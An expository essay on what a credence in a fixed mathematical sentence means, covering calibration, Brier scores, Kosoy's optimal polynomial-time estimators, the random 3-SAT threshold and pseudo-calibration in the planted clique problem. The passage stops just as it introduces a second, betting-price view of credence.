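# Calibration over random instances and credence in a single logical fact

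## Fixed sentences, random instances and what calibration means

A credence is a degree of belief in a sentence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Most forecasters hold credences about events, such as rain tomorrow, that depend on facts nobody has observed yet. People can be just as unsure of a mathematical sentence, such as the claim that a given seven-digit number is prime, even though its truth is already fixed and can be worked out from the number alone. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what a credence in such a sentence expresses and what makes one credence better than another.

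Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, sets up the problem with a bet between two friends who see a car with the number plate 7614829. One friend, who is bad at mental arithmetic and is only guessing, bets that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1, so the other wins ten dollars for every dollar staked if it is prime. The bet is worth taking for anyone whose credence in "7614829 is prime" exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. "7614829 is prime" is a fixed sentence, meaning one particular mathematical statement named in advance.

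The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 7614829 the logarithm is about 15.8, so the frequency is about 0.06, and the bet is a bad one at that figure. But 7614829 is odd, and primes are twice as frequent among odd numbers because 2 is the only even prime. Its digits add up to 37, which rules out 3 as a divisor, and its last digit rules out 5. Kosoy multiplies 0.06 by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 to get about 22% (nearer 24% without rounding the first figure), and has the walker accept the bet. The walker loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099, as a footnote shows.

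The walker need not stop at 5. One in every p numbers is a multiple of the prime p, and the only prime among those multiples is p itself. Each prime p that does not divide the number therefore multiplies the credence that it is prime by p/(p − 1). The calculation continues as follows.

| Primes ruled out as divisors | Product of the factors p/(p − 1) | Credence in "7614829 is prime" |
|---|---|---|
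| none | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 3.75 | 0.24 |
| all up to 31 | 6.54 | 0.41 |
| all up to 73 | 7.93 | 0.50 |
| all up to 199 | 9.63 | 0.61 |
| all up to 269 | 10.08 | 0.64 |
| 271 divides the number | – | 0 |

For 57 primes in a row the credence climbs, and at the 58th it drops to nothing. Every step before the last used a correct frequency for a narrower class of numbers, and every one of them moved the credence further from the truth. (The frequencies are correct to a good approximation. The multiplication rule treats divisibility by different primes as independent, which fails for large primes: carried on to the square root of the number, about 2,759, it would stop near 0.89, when a number that survives all those divisions is certainly prime. At 269 the discrepancy is still small.)

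No step was faulty. Suppose the credence is c and the next prime to try is p. With probability 1/p the division succeeds and the credence falls to 0. With probability (p − 1)/p it fails and the credence rises to c × p/(p − 1). The average of the two outcomes is exactly c, so the walker has no reason to expect the test to raise or lower the credence on average. Of the numbers this size that survive division as far as 269, some 63 or 64 in every hundred are prime, and this one happens to be composite.

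### Why classical probability allows only 0 or 1

Strictly read, probability theory permits none of the figures in the table except the last. For a frequentist, a probability is the long-run frequency of a repeatable event, but the number is either prime or not, so the frequency can only be 0 or 1. A Bayesian treats probabilities as degrees of confidence, but Kosoy points out that in classical Bayesian theory, uncertainty comes only from a lack of information, and the digits 7614829 contain all the information needed to determine whether the number is prime.

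If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, since B holds wherever A does. The axioms of arithmetic imply that 271 × 28099 = 7614829, and therefore that 7614829 is composite. Anyone who gives the axioms probability 1 must therefore give "7614829 is composite" probability 1 and "7614829 is prime" probability 0. By the same argument, every decidable sentence, meaning one that the background theory proves or refutes, must have probability 1 or 0.

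The difficulty also appears if a probability is treated as a weight spread over possible worlds. Before a coin lands there are two such worlds, and a person can describe each without contradiction. With the number plate, one of the two descriptions contradicts itself. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so there is no sensible world of that kind to carry 24% of the weight, and no way to say what else would be true in it.

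The rule requires a person to draw every consequence of everything they believe, instantly and without effort. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this difficulty with a bet on a remote digit of pi. The plate is a much easier case. Trial division by at most about 400 primes would settle it, which takes a computer an instant but is far too much work for a pedestrian. Kosoy concludes that the work computation takes is a second source of uncertainty, and that intermediate credences are appropriate for uncertainty of this kind. On this view, a credence of 0.06 suits someone who knows only how large the number is, 0.24 suits someone who has glanced at its digits, and 0.64 suits someone who has done 57 divisions. All three have the same information but have done different amounts of work with it.

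A known procedure can settle a bet on the primality of 7614829 within a known time. Kosoy compares this sentence with two harder ones. A bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors) might never pay out. Finding an odd perfect number would refute the sentence, but no one can say in advance how long to search, and a proof would settle the bet only for people certain that the theory behind the proof is consistent. The continuum hypothesis is harder still. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. If credence in a simple, decidable sentence has no clear meaning, then credence in these harder sentences has none either.

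### Calibration and the Brier score

Judging whether 0.24 was a good credence requires a standard other than the truth of the one sentence, since 0 scores best by that standard. The usual standard is performance over many cases, which requires an instance distribution, the probability distribution from which formulas, numbers or programs are drawn as queries. In Kosoy's formal version, a problem consists of a set of inputs for which the right answer is "yes" and a family of distributions over inputs, one for each size. "Is x prime?" is therefore incomplete as a problem until a distribution for x is given, for example by saying that x is a random seven-digit number.

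A forecaster is calibrated if about a fraction p of the cases given credence p are true. Since a forecaster may never use exactly the same number twice, Kosoy defines calibration with intervals. Among inputs whose forecast lies between a and b, the share of true cases must also lie between a and b, up to an error that shrinks as the size grows.

Calibration measures whether credences match how often the sentences are true, but not whether the credences are useful. A common measure of usefulness is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 or 0), averaged over cases, with lower scores being better. For example, two forecasters might assess the same ten sentences, half of them true. One varies the forecast from sentence to sentence, and the other gives every sentence 0.5.

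| Sentence | Truth value | Varied forecast | Squared error | Constant forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
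| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, since four of the five sentences at 0.8 are true, as are one of the five at 0.2 and five of the ten at 0.5. Yet the constant forecast doesn't distinguish sentence 1 from sentence 10, and anyone who knows the base rate (the overall share of true sentences) can produce it without reading the sentences. Only the Brier score separates the two forecasters, at 0.25 for the constant forecast and 0.16 for the other. A calibrated forecast of p adds p(1 − p) to the score on average, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so a calibrated forecaster can improve the score only by sorting sentences into groups with forecasts closer to 0 or 1.

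Boldness alone does not give the best score. A forecaster who rounds 0.8 up to 1 and 0.2 down to 0 leans the right way on the same eight sentences, but takes a full-point penalty for each of the two misses and ends with a score of 0.20. In general, if a fraction q of some group of cases is true and the forecaster gives them all credence p, the average squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. A scoring rule is called "proper" if, as here, the best policy is to report the actual frequency. Kosoy builds on the Brier score for this reason, and defines an optimal polynomial-time estimator as an efficient algorithm whose mean squared error no other efficient algorithm beats by more than a negligible amount. Even the constant 1/2 can be optimal in this sense. If there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute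 and hard to reverse, then on some yes-or-no problems no efficient algorithm does appreciably better than answering 1/2 every time.

For the number plate, the squared error on the single sentence "7614829 is prime" rises from 0.004 at the start to 0.056 after the walker has ruled out 2, 3 and 5, and to 0.40 after 269. Over all numbers of about that size, the average squared error of the same procedure falls from 0.059 to 0.048 to 0.023. Most numbers have a small factor, which the sieve finds, and it correctly gives them a credence of 0. Only about one number in ten survives to 269, and the survivors get a credence that matches the frequency of primes among them. The sieve therefore stays calibrated throughout and its Brier score improves with every prime, even though its error on this particular plate grows until the last moment.

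### Random formulas and the satisfiability threshold

Much of the evidence on calibrated predictions of mathematical facts comes from another problem, Boolean satisfiability. A Boolean formula combines variables that can be true or false, and it is satisfiable if some way of setting the variables makes the formula true. In the version called 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables, some of which may be negated. A clause is true if at least one of its negated variables is false or at least one of its other variables is true. The formula is true only if all its clauses are true.

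*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) recasts such formulas as menus. Each dish is a variable and each diner a clause, and a diner is content if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. In one example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, Ada likes pie and dislikes burger and ravioli, and four more diners have their own likes and dislikes. With five dishes there are 32 possible orders. All six diners are content with an order that includes ratatouille and leaves out the burger, so the formula is satisfiable. With 200 dishes, the number of possible orders has 61 digits, which is too many to check one by one.

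Each clause in a random 3-SAT formula contains three distinct variables picked at random, each negated with probability 1/2 (Vorobyev, 2026, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*). The chance that a formula is satisfiable depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. Almost every formula is satisfiable when the ratio is low, because few clauses leave plenty of freedom in choosing values, and almost none is when the ratio is high.

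A rough calculation gives an upper limit on where the change comes. A clause rules out one of the eight settings of its three variables, so any given assignment satisfies m random clauses with probability (7/8)^m. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, so the expected number that satisfy the whole formula is 2^n × (7/8)^m. Once m/n passes about 5.19, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, and almost all formulas are unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower, because just below 5.19 the typical formula has no solutions, but a few rare formulas have so many that the average stays high. In *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina used a technique from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate a threshold for 3-SAT of about 4.267 clauses per variable, which they offered as a conjecture.

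Mathematicians have since proved part of the picture. According to *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026), Carenini and shortly afterwards an internal OpenAI model proved in 2026 that there is a fixed threshold for every clause length of three or more. As the number of variables grows, the share of satisfiable formulas tends to 1 at any ratio below the threshold and to 0 at any ratio above it. The proof does not give the threshold's value for 3-SAT. Vorobyev proved that it cannot exceed 4.268, just above the physicists' figure, but the best lower bound Gamarnik lists is 3.52.

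The theorem describes the limit as formulas grow, and it doesn't determine the share of formulas that are satisfiable at the threshold itself. In *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, Lundow and Markström (2017) measured the ratio of clauses to variables at which half of the formulas of a given size are satisfiable. They sampled up to four million formulas at each ratio and ran a standard solver on every one. The halfway point was 4.290 at 100 variables, 4.266 at 200 and 4.262 at 375. Assuming that it keeps falling as formulas grow, they put the limit at 4.262 or less and doubted the prediction of 4.267. The difference hardly matters for credence. Either way, a random formula with 200 variables and 853 clauses has about a 50% chance of being satisfiable.

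That "likely" refers to the random drawing of the formula. Gamarnik presents the proof using a process that adds random clauses one at a time to an empty formula. At some clause the formula becomes unsatisfiable, and it stays that way whatever is added later. Just before that point some variables are frozen, meaning that they take the same value in every remaining solution. The next clause makes the formula unsatisfiable exactly when all three of its variables are frozen, each at the value the clause rejects. With f frozen variables out of n, a random clause of length three does this with probability (f/2n)³. Every formula in a sequence is either satisfiable or unsatisfiable, so the smooth curve from 1 down to 0 appears only when one averages over many sequences. At 200 variables, 853 is the median position of the last clause that leaves the formula satisfiable.

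Far from the threshold, a constant forecast does very well. Near it, the constant forecast of 0.5 is still calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible for a calibrated forecaster. Solver running time also has a pronounced peak around the threshold, as Hazra and colleagues show by plotting it against the ratio. Lundow and Markström processed millions of formulas per ratio at 200 variables but only 14,000 at 375. So at moderate sizes, one can ask a predictor for a credence and then run the solver to score it.

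For large formulas there may be no such check. No known method decides every formula quickly, and whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Satisfiability is one of tens of thousands of problems so related that a fast method for any one would give fast methods for all the others. Computer scientists used to rely on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time, for large enough formulas, grows more slowly than any such exponential. This may have no practical effect. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* examines a similar algorithm, which OpenAI announced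 in the same month, and calculates that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. For now, a reasoner facing a large formula near the threshold is in the same position as the walker with the number plate.

### The question and three answers to it

Suppose a predictor has assigned credence 0.7 to the satisfiability of many random formulas, and about 70% of them turned out to be satisfiable. Someone now writes down a particular formula, and the predictor again assigns 0.7. The axioms already imply whether this formula is satisfiable. Is the predictor's calibration on random formulas a reason to have credence 0.7 that this fixed one is satisfiable?

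A class frequency does not by itself settle what credence to have about the formula, because the formula belongs to many classes and their frequencies may differ. These classes include the formulas with the same ratio of clauses to variables, those with the same number of frozen variables, and those to which this predictor gives 0.7. The plate number likewise belonged to the odd numbers, to the numbers with no prime factor below 271, and to the class that contains only 7614829, where the frequency of primes is 0. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such classes the reference class problem.

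There are three main positions on what the 0.7 could be. The first holds that a credence is a frequency over a distribution of instances, so a fixed sentence has a credence only as a possible draw from such a distribution. The second holds that a credence is a price at which one would buy or sell a bet on the sentence, and that a system of prices is good if no efficient trader can exploit it for unlimited gain. The third holds that a credence is a judgement about the one sentence and must fit the reasons for and against that sentence, whatever happens in other cases.

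## The first position: a credence is a frequency over an instance distribution

If a credence is a frequency over an instance distribution, a credence of 0.7 that a formula is satisfiable means that about 70% of a certain group of formulas are satisfiable. The group consists of the formulas from the same source that no quick calculation can usefully tell apart from this one. The credence can be 0.7 even though this formula's own status is already fixed, because it describes the whole group.

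The best argument for the view is that ordinary probability works in the same way. Suppose someone rolls a die and reports only that the number is even. The probability of a six is then 1/3, although the die has already landed. Kosoy points out that we can find the right probability in such cases without mentioning conditional probability. Among all rules that guess from the report alone whether the die shows a six, the one that guesses 1/3 after "even" and 0 after "odd" has the lowest mean squared error. A probability is thus the best approximation to the truth that a permitted rule can give. For the die, the permitted rules are those that use only the report, and for a mathematical question they are those that an efficient algorithm can carry out.

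Kosoy calls the resulting theory Bayesian because its numbers represent the uncertainty of a reasoner with limited time. But its definitions all refer to averages over an instance distribution. Someone who holds the first position can therefore adopt the whole theory and add their own claim that a credence needs no meaning beyond such averages.

### Optimal estimators

A problem of the kind already described, with its set L of "yes" inputs and its family D of distributions D^k, one for each size k, is called a distributional decision problem and written (D, L). Inputs are strings of bits. Write L(x) = 1 if the answer for x is "yes" and L(x) = 0 if it is "no". An algorithm P that runs in time polynomial in k is an optimal polynomial-time estimator for (D, L) if every other such algorithm Q satisfies

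E[(P(x) − L(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − L(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over inputs x drawn from D^k. The term ε(k) may depend on Q but must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. Some slack is unavoidable, since a rival can always have the answers to finitely many questions built in.

The pair (D, L) comes from average-case complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are on typical inputs rather than the worst ones. Researchers in that field usually look for an algorithm that gives the exact answer on all but a negligible share of inputs. In Kosoy's terms, this is a perfect estimator, one whose mean squared error is negligible. An optimal estimator may have a large error, as long as no efficient estimator has a noticeably smaller one.

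### Errors that no efficient test can find

Suppose that half the formulas from some source are satisfiable, and that a forecaster gives each one a 0.5 probability of being satisfiable. The formulas are too large to solve reliably, but a quick search finds a solution for 20% of them. The forecaster is calibrated but could do better. Raising the forecast to 1 for that 20% cuts the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.20. Three in eight of the remaining formulas are satisfiable, and lowering their forecast to 0.375 cuts the error further, to 0.1875.

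Kosoy turns this kind of criticism into a second, stronger condition on P. A test is any efficient algorithm S that takes an input and its forecast and returns a number within fixed bounds. The condition is that, for every test S,

|E[(P(x) − L(x)) × S(x, P(x))]| ≤ ε(k).

In other words, the forecaster's error is uncorrelated with anything an efficient algorithm can compute. In the example, S is 1 if the quick search succeeds and 0 otherwise. The forecast is 0.5 too low on a fifth of the formulas, so the average product of the error and S is −0.1 and the constant forecast fails.

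The two conditions are almost equivalent. Suppose that S stays between −1 and 1 and that its average product with the error of P is c. Replacing P by P − cS changes the mean squared error by −2c² + c²E[S²], which is a reduction of at least c². If no efficient algorithm can reduce the error by more than ε, then c can't be larger than √ε. In the other direction, the difference between P and any rival Q is itself a test. If the error of P is uncorrelated with that difference, a short calculation shows that Q can't have a noticeably smaller error. (The first half of the proof allows the algorithms a little "advice", meaning extra input that depends on the size of the question but not on the question itself.)

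This gives the first position a partial answer to the reference class problem. An optimal estimator's forecasts must be right on average within every class that an efficient algorithm can recognise, unless the class is very small. Machine-learning researchers call a similar requirement multicalibration. Kosoy also shows that reweighting the instance distribution by an efficiently computable factor leaves an estimator optimal, with an error term that grows as the favoured instances become rarer. The choice of distribution therefore matters less than it first appears.

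Ordinary calibration follows as a special case. Let α be the share of inputs whose forecast lies between a and b. Kosoy proves that the fraction of true cases among these inputs lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α). If ε is one in a million and the group makes up 1% of the distribution, the margin is 0.01. If the group makes up only one millionth of the distribution, the margin is 1, so the theorem allows any frequency.

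### The rules of probability

A number that measures uncertainty should obey the usual rules for combining probabilities. Kosoy proves versions of several of these rules, mostly for estimators that meet the stronger condition.

The simplest property is additivity. Suppose P₁ is an optimal estimator for whether a formula has exactly one solution, and P₂ is one for whether it has more than one. Then P₁ + P₂ is an optimal estimator for whether the formula is satisfiable. The error of the sum is the sum of the two errors, so if neither error is correlated with any test, their sum isn't either.

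Conditional probability has two natural definitions here. One can divide the credence that a formula has exactly one solution, say 0.1, by the credence that it is satisfiable, say 0.5, and get 0.2. Or one can remove the unsatisfiable formulas from the distribution and look for an optimal estimator on the rest. Kosoy proves that the division gives an optimal estimator for the reduced distribution if satisfiable formulas are not too rare.

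The division also gives a number for unsatisfiable formulas. For such a formula, the condition in "if it is satisfiable, it has exactly one solution" is false, and logically anything follows from it. But a reasoner who can't tell that the condition is false still needs a credence. Kosoy shows that when the condition is hard enough to rule out, any two optimal estimators for the conditional problem nearly agree on average over the whole distribution, including the cases where the condition fails.

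The product rule applies when two questions are independent, which informally means that learning the answer to one gives no information about the other that an efficient algorithm could use. In one case Kosoy works out, the input consists of a formula and a separate puzzle, and anyone can efficiently generate such puzzles together with their answers. Being told the puzzle's answer can't help with the formula, because a reasoner could already generate any number of solved puzzles. If the optimal credences are 0.3 for the formula and 0.5 for the puzzle, then 0.15 is an optimal credence that both answers are "yes".

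### A problem on which 1/2 is the best answer

One-way functions supply the puzzles and the clearest example of an intermediate credence in a settled fact. Let f be a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Someone draws two random strings x and y of k bits each and publishes f(x) and y. The question is whether the number of positions at which both x and y have a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and y = 0110, both strings have a 1 only at the third position, so the number is one and the answer is "yes".

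The published strings determine the answer, because only one x gives f(x). Yet Goldreich and Levin proved that no efficient algorithm can guess it with a success rate noticeably above 1/2. Computer scientists call such a bit a hard-core predicate of the function.

Kosoy deduces that the constant 1/2, whose mean squared error is exactly 1/4, is an optimal estimator for this problem. Suppose an efficient algorithm Q had an error of 1/4 − δ. A guesser that answers "yes" with probability Q would be wrong on each question with probability |Q − L|. The average of this is at most √(1/4 − δ), which is at most 1/2 − δ. The guesser would then be right with probability at least 1/2 + δ, so by Goldreich and Levin's theorem δ must be negligible.

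The person who drew x can work out the answer at once and should give it a credence of 0 or 1. Everyone else faces the same question with the same fixed answer, but can do no better on average than a credence of 1/2. On the first position, the way the questions were produced and the limits of efficient algorithms fully explain the 1/2.

### When an optimal estimator exists

Proving that a particular estimator is optimal is usually hard, because it requires showing that no efficient algorithm can improve on it. Kosoy instead proves two general theorems on when such estimators exist. In both, the estimator receives a time allowance t as well as the size of the input, because the right credence depends on how long the reasoner can think, as it did with the number plate.

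One theorem covers every distributional decision problem, including those that no algorithm can solve, but its estimator relies on advice. For each input size and time allowance t, the advice is the program of at most around log t bits that has the lowest mean squared error when run for t steps. The estimator runs this program on the input. Kosoy suggests thinking of the advice as the result of a slow computation done beforehand, although for some problems no computation could find it.

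An estimator can be optimal here even though a rival allowed t² or t³ steps could run a better program. The error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so most increases in the allowance reduce it only slightly. The theorem uses a looser standard than "negligible", requiring only that the remaining error be small on a kind of average over a huge range of allowances. Under this standard, even some slower algorithms, such as those whose running time grows like k^(log k), count as giving complete certainty.

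The other theorem applies to samplable problems, for which an efficient procedure can generate random instances together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. Kosoy compares this to an exam where the examiner knows the answers but the candidate can't easily find them. Here the estimator learns from sampled examples and needs no advice beyond what the sampling procedure uses.

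1. Let l be the whole part of log₂(t + 2), and generate l⁴ solved instances.
2. Run every program of up to l bits on all these instances, for t steps each.
3. Choose the program with the lowest mean squared error, and run it on the question at hand.

With an allowance of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, l is 20. The procedure then runs 2,097,151 programs on each of 160,000 solved instances, which takes up to about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, and even the longest of these programs, at 20 bits, is shorter than three characters of text. The method is of no practical use, although its running time is polynomial. It does show that, for problems of this kind, a search through solved examples is enough to find a credence that no efficient algorithm can improve on, at least in the limit.

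The hard-core problem is samplable, because anyone can draw x and y and compute the rest. For many problems, there is no known way to generate solved instances that are as hard as unsolved ones. Kosoy also finds a complete problem for the NP problems whose instances can be efficiently generated without their answers. Under suitable conditions, an optimal estimator for this complete problem would give one for every other problem in the group. The theorem on advice provides such an estimator, but none exists without advice unless randomised algorithms can solve certain NP problems much faster than Kosoy expects. It is an open question whether a fixed number of bits of advice would be enough.

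### What the theory leaves open at a single instance

Suppose P and Q are both optimal, in the stronger sense, for the same problem. Kosoy proves that E[(P(x) − Q(x))²] is then negligible, so the two estimators nearly agree on average. P − Q is a test, so it is uncorrelated with the errors of both P and Q. Those errors differ by exactly P − Q, so P − Q is uncorrelated with itself, which means that its average square is negligible.

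But this doesn't fix the value at any one instance. In the hard-core problem, consider the instances in which x happens to consist of k zeros. Since x has no 1s, the answer is "no" whatever y is. Three estimators treat these instances differently:

| Estimator | Credence in "yes" if x is all zeros | Credence in "yes" otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Correctly patched | 0 | 1/2 |
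| Wrongly patched | 1 | 1/2 |

The patched estimators are efficient, since they only need to compute f for the string of zeros and compare the result with the published value. All three estimators are optimal, because a random x is all zeros with probability 2^(−k), which is negligible. So a fixed sentence can have a credence of 0, 1/2 or 1, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the correct one. The same is true of any set of instances with negligible total weight, provided an efficient algorithm can recognise the set.

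There are nine million seven-digit numbers, so changing the credence for 7614829 alone changes the mean squared error over all of them by at most one part in nine million. (Strictly, the theory does not even reproduce the 22% from Kosoy's own example. Primality can be tested in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator must be almost certain about almost every large number. Kosoy suggests that a version limited to fast parallel algorithms might handle the example.)

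Narrowing the distribution until it contains only the sentence of interest does not help either. *A different type of pseudo* (Barak, 2015) uses a remote digit of π as one of two examples to introduce the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians. Suppose that for each size k the only question is whether the digit of π at position 10^k is odd. The seemingly sensible credence of 1/2 is not optimal here. Its squared error is always 1/4, while a constant credence of 0 has no error whenever the digit is even, and a constant credence of 1 has none whenever it is odd. At least one of these cases occurs for infinitely many k, so at least one of the constants beats 1/2 by 1/4 infinitely often.

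Kosoy proves a general result of this kind for estimators without advice. If the answer depends only on the size k, every optimal estimator is perfect, so no optimal estimator exists when no efficient algorithm can compute the answers. This is because an estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice remains optimal when compared with algorithms that have a fixed number of advice bits, and one bit for each size is enough to store the answer. So when every class has only one member, there are no intermediate credences, as the classical objection implies.

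This helps explain the limits that Kosoy places on the theory. Kosoy finds it much less clear that a sentence such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since a bet on it might never pay out. The sentence also comes without a distribution. Gaifman and others have tried to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language. Kosoy objects that their constructions either require unrealistic amounts of computation, in some cases solving problems that no computer can solve, or give much weaker grounds for calling the numbers probabilities.

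The formalism allows such sentences, because the theorem on advice applies to any set L, including the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, once someone has chosen a distribution over sentences. The resulting estimator would assign a probability to the sentence about odd perfect numbers. But this probability would depend on how often other sentences from the distribution are true, and we could not check it against a list of known answers, because many of the answers are unknown. A defender of the first position can accept this and say that the question of that one sentence's probability is incomplete.

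### Beliefs about one graph, defined by averages over many

Research on the planted clique problem supplies the first position with a definite number for each individual object, which optimal estimators do not provide. A clique in a graph is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. In a random graph with a million vertices, where a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined, the largest clique almost certainly has no more than about 40 members. A larger one can be planted by picking, say, 100 vertices at random and joining every pair of them. The problem is to find these vertices in the finished graph. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best polynomial-time algorithms succeed only when the clique has at least on the order of √n members, where n is the number of vertices; for a million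 vertices, √n is 1,000.

Barak's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016) discusses the probability that vertex 17 of a particular graph belongs to the planted clique. The graph determines the clique, but an observer without the time to find it can still use a vertex's number of neighbours as evidence. A vertex with fewer than 99 neighbours can't be in a clique of 100, and one with unusually many is slightly more likely to be in it than the rest.

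Barak and colleagues describe the observer's task as a game. Alice plants a clique in a random graph and sends the graph to Bob, who estimates a quantity that depends on the clique, such as whether vertex 17 is in it. Bob is calibrated if the average of his estimates over many graphs equals the average of the true values. For vertex 17, he can achieve this without looking at the graph by always answering ω/n, where ω is the size of the clique and n is the number of vertices. To rule out such answers, the condition has to hold for many quantities at once, including those that combine facts about the clique with facts about the graph.

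Barak and colleagues also require a condition they call pseudo-calibration. Bob receives ordinary random graphs, with no planted clique, and estimates the same quantities as if there were one. The average of these estimates must equal the average of the true values over graphs that do have a planted clique. The rationale is that Bob's beliefs should not differ between two kinds of graph that Bob can't tell apart. Barak compares beliefs about the missing clique to the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. Similarly, a reasoner who can't tell whether a formula near the satisfiability threshold is satisfiable may still have a credence that variable 17 is true in a satisfying assignment, even if no such assignment exists.

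The condition covers only "simple" quantities, which are low-degree polynomials in two sets of variables. Each pair of vertices has a variable equal to +1 if they are joined and −1 if not, and each vertex has a variable equal to 1 if it is in the clique and 0 if not. The estimates must also be low-degree polynomials in the graph. Once the degrees are chosen, these requirements together determine Bob's estimates completely.

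The calculation is simplest when each vertex joins the planted clique independently with probability ω/n, as in *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023). Take any set of pairs of vertices and multiply their values of +1 and −1 together. If vertex 17 and all the vertices in these pairs belong to the clique, every pair is joined and the product is 1. If vertex 17 is in the clique but one of the others is not, at least one pair is still a coin toss and the product averages to 0. The average of the product, counted only when vertex 17 is in the clique, is therefore (ω/n)^v, where v is the number of vertices involved, including vertex 17. Pseudo-calibration makes these averages the coefficients of Bob's estimate, which begins

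ω/n + (ω/n)² × (neighbours of 17 − non-neighbours of 17) + …

Suppose the graph has a million vertices, ω is 100, and vertex 17 has 501,000 neighbours, about 1,000 more than expected. The first term is 0.0001. The second is 0.00000001 × 2,001, or about 0.00002, so the estimate rises to 0.00012. Later terms account for triangles and larger patterns. Barak derives an update of the same form from Bayes' theorem. Clique members tend to have more neighbours than other vertices, by about 50 in this example, so a high count is evidence of membership. Pseudo-calibration produces the correction without requiring anyone to treat neighbours as evidence.

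Earlier researchers had chosen the estimates by hand. Feige and Krauthgamer gave every vertex a credence of ω/n, however many neighbours it had, and gave probability 0 to any set of vertices that was not a clique. This respects the strict logical constraints but ignores weak evidence. Barak and colleagues show that for larger cliques, ignoring this evidence makes the estimates incoherent, because they give some squared quantity a negative average, which is impossible for real numbers. Researchers could repair the simplest violations one at a time, but each repair created new violations. Requiring agreement on average for all simple quantities at once solved the problem. This counts in favour of the first position, because a condition on averages over many graphs made the beliefs about each single graph coherent.

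The construction was meant to prove a limit on the sum-of-squares algorithm, a general method for optimisation problems whose power and running time increase with its degree, d. The method can be read as a restricted proof system. To show that it can't rule out a clique of size ω in a graph, it is enough to find estimates for that graph that look like averages over a real distribution of such cliques. The estimates must be additive, assign 0 to two unjoined vertices both being in the clique, imply a total clique size of ω, and never give a negative average to the square of a polynomial of degree up to d/2. *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* describes pseudo-calibration as a heuristic for finding candidate estimates, which satisfy, exactly or approximately, the equations that always hold in the planted graphs.

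All the applications in that 2020 paper start from it. The condition on squares needs a separate proof, which takes up most of the paper by Barak and colleagues.

They prove that, for almost every random graph, the estimates meet all the conditions if ω is at most n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)), where c is a constant. For any fixed d, the exponent approaches 1/2 as n grows. The algorithm therefore can't rule out a clique of nearly √n vertices in a graph whose largest clique has only about 2 log₂ n.

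Bob's credence about vertex 17 is thus a definite number for each graph, and nobody can change it on one graph alone, as one can with an optimal estimator. Two polynomials that differ on exactly one graph must differ in a term that involves every pair of vertices, and the degree limit forbids such terms. But the number still depends on the degree limit and on how the clique is planted, and the graph determines neither. Barak and colleagues defend their way of planting it as the least committal prior, because it makes all sets of the right size equally likely.

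The number is not close to the truth about the individual graph either. If the graph contains a planted clique, the correct value for vertex 17 is 0 or 1, and Barak and colleagues say that their estimates are nowhere near the true conditional expectations. They present the estimates as an observer's subjective beliefs, not as frequencies, and claim only that these beliefs capture every inference available in one restricted proof system. Barak hopes for a theory that would do the same for all observers with limited computing power, but writes that it is "still waiting to be discovered".

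## The second position: a credence is a price that no efficient trader can exploit

According to the second position, a credence of 0.7 in a sentence is a price. Someone who holds it would buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A single fixed sentence can have such a price without belonging to a group of similar sentences. A set of prices is good if nobody can make money from them without risking a loss.

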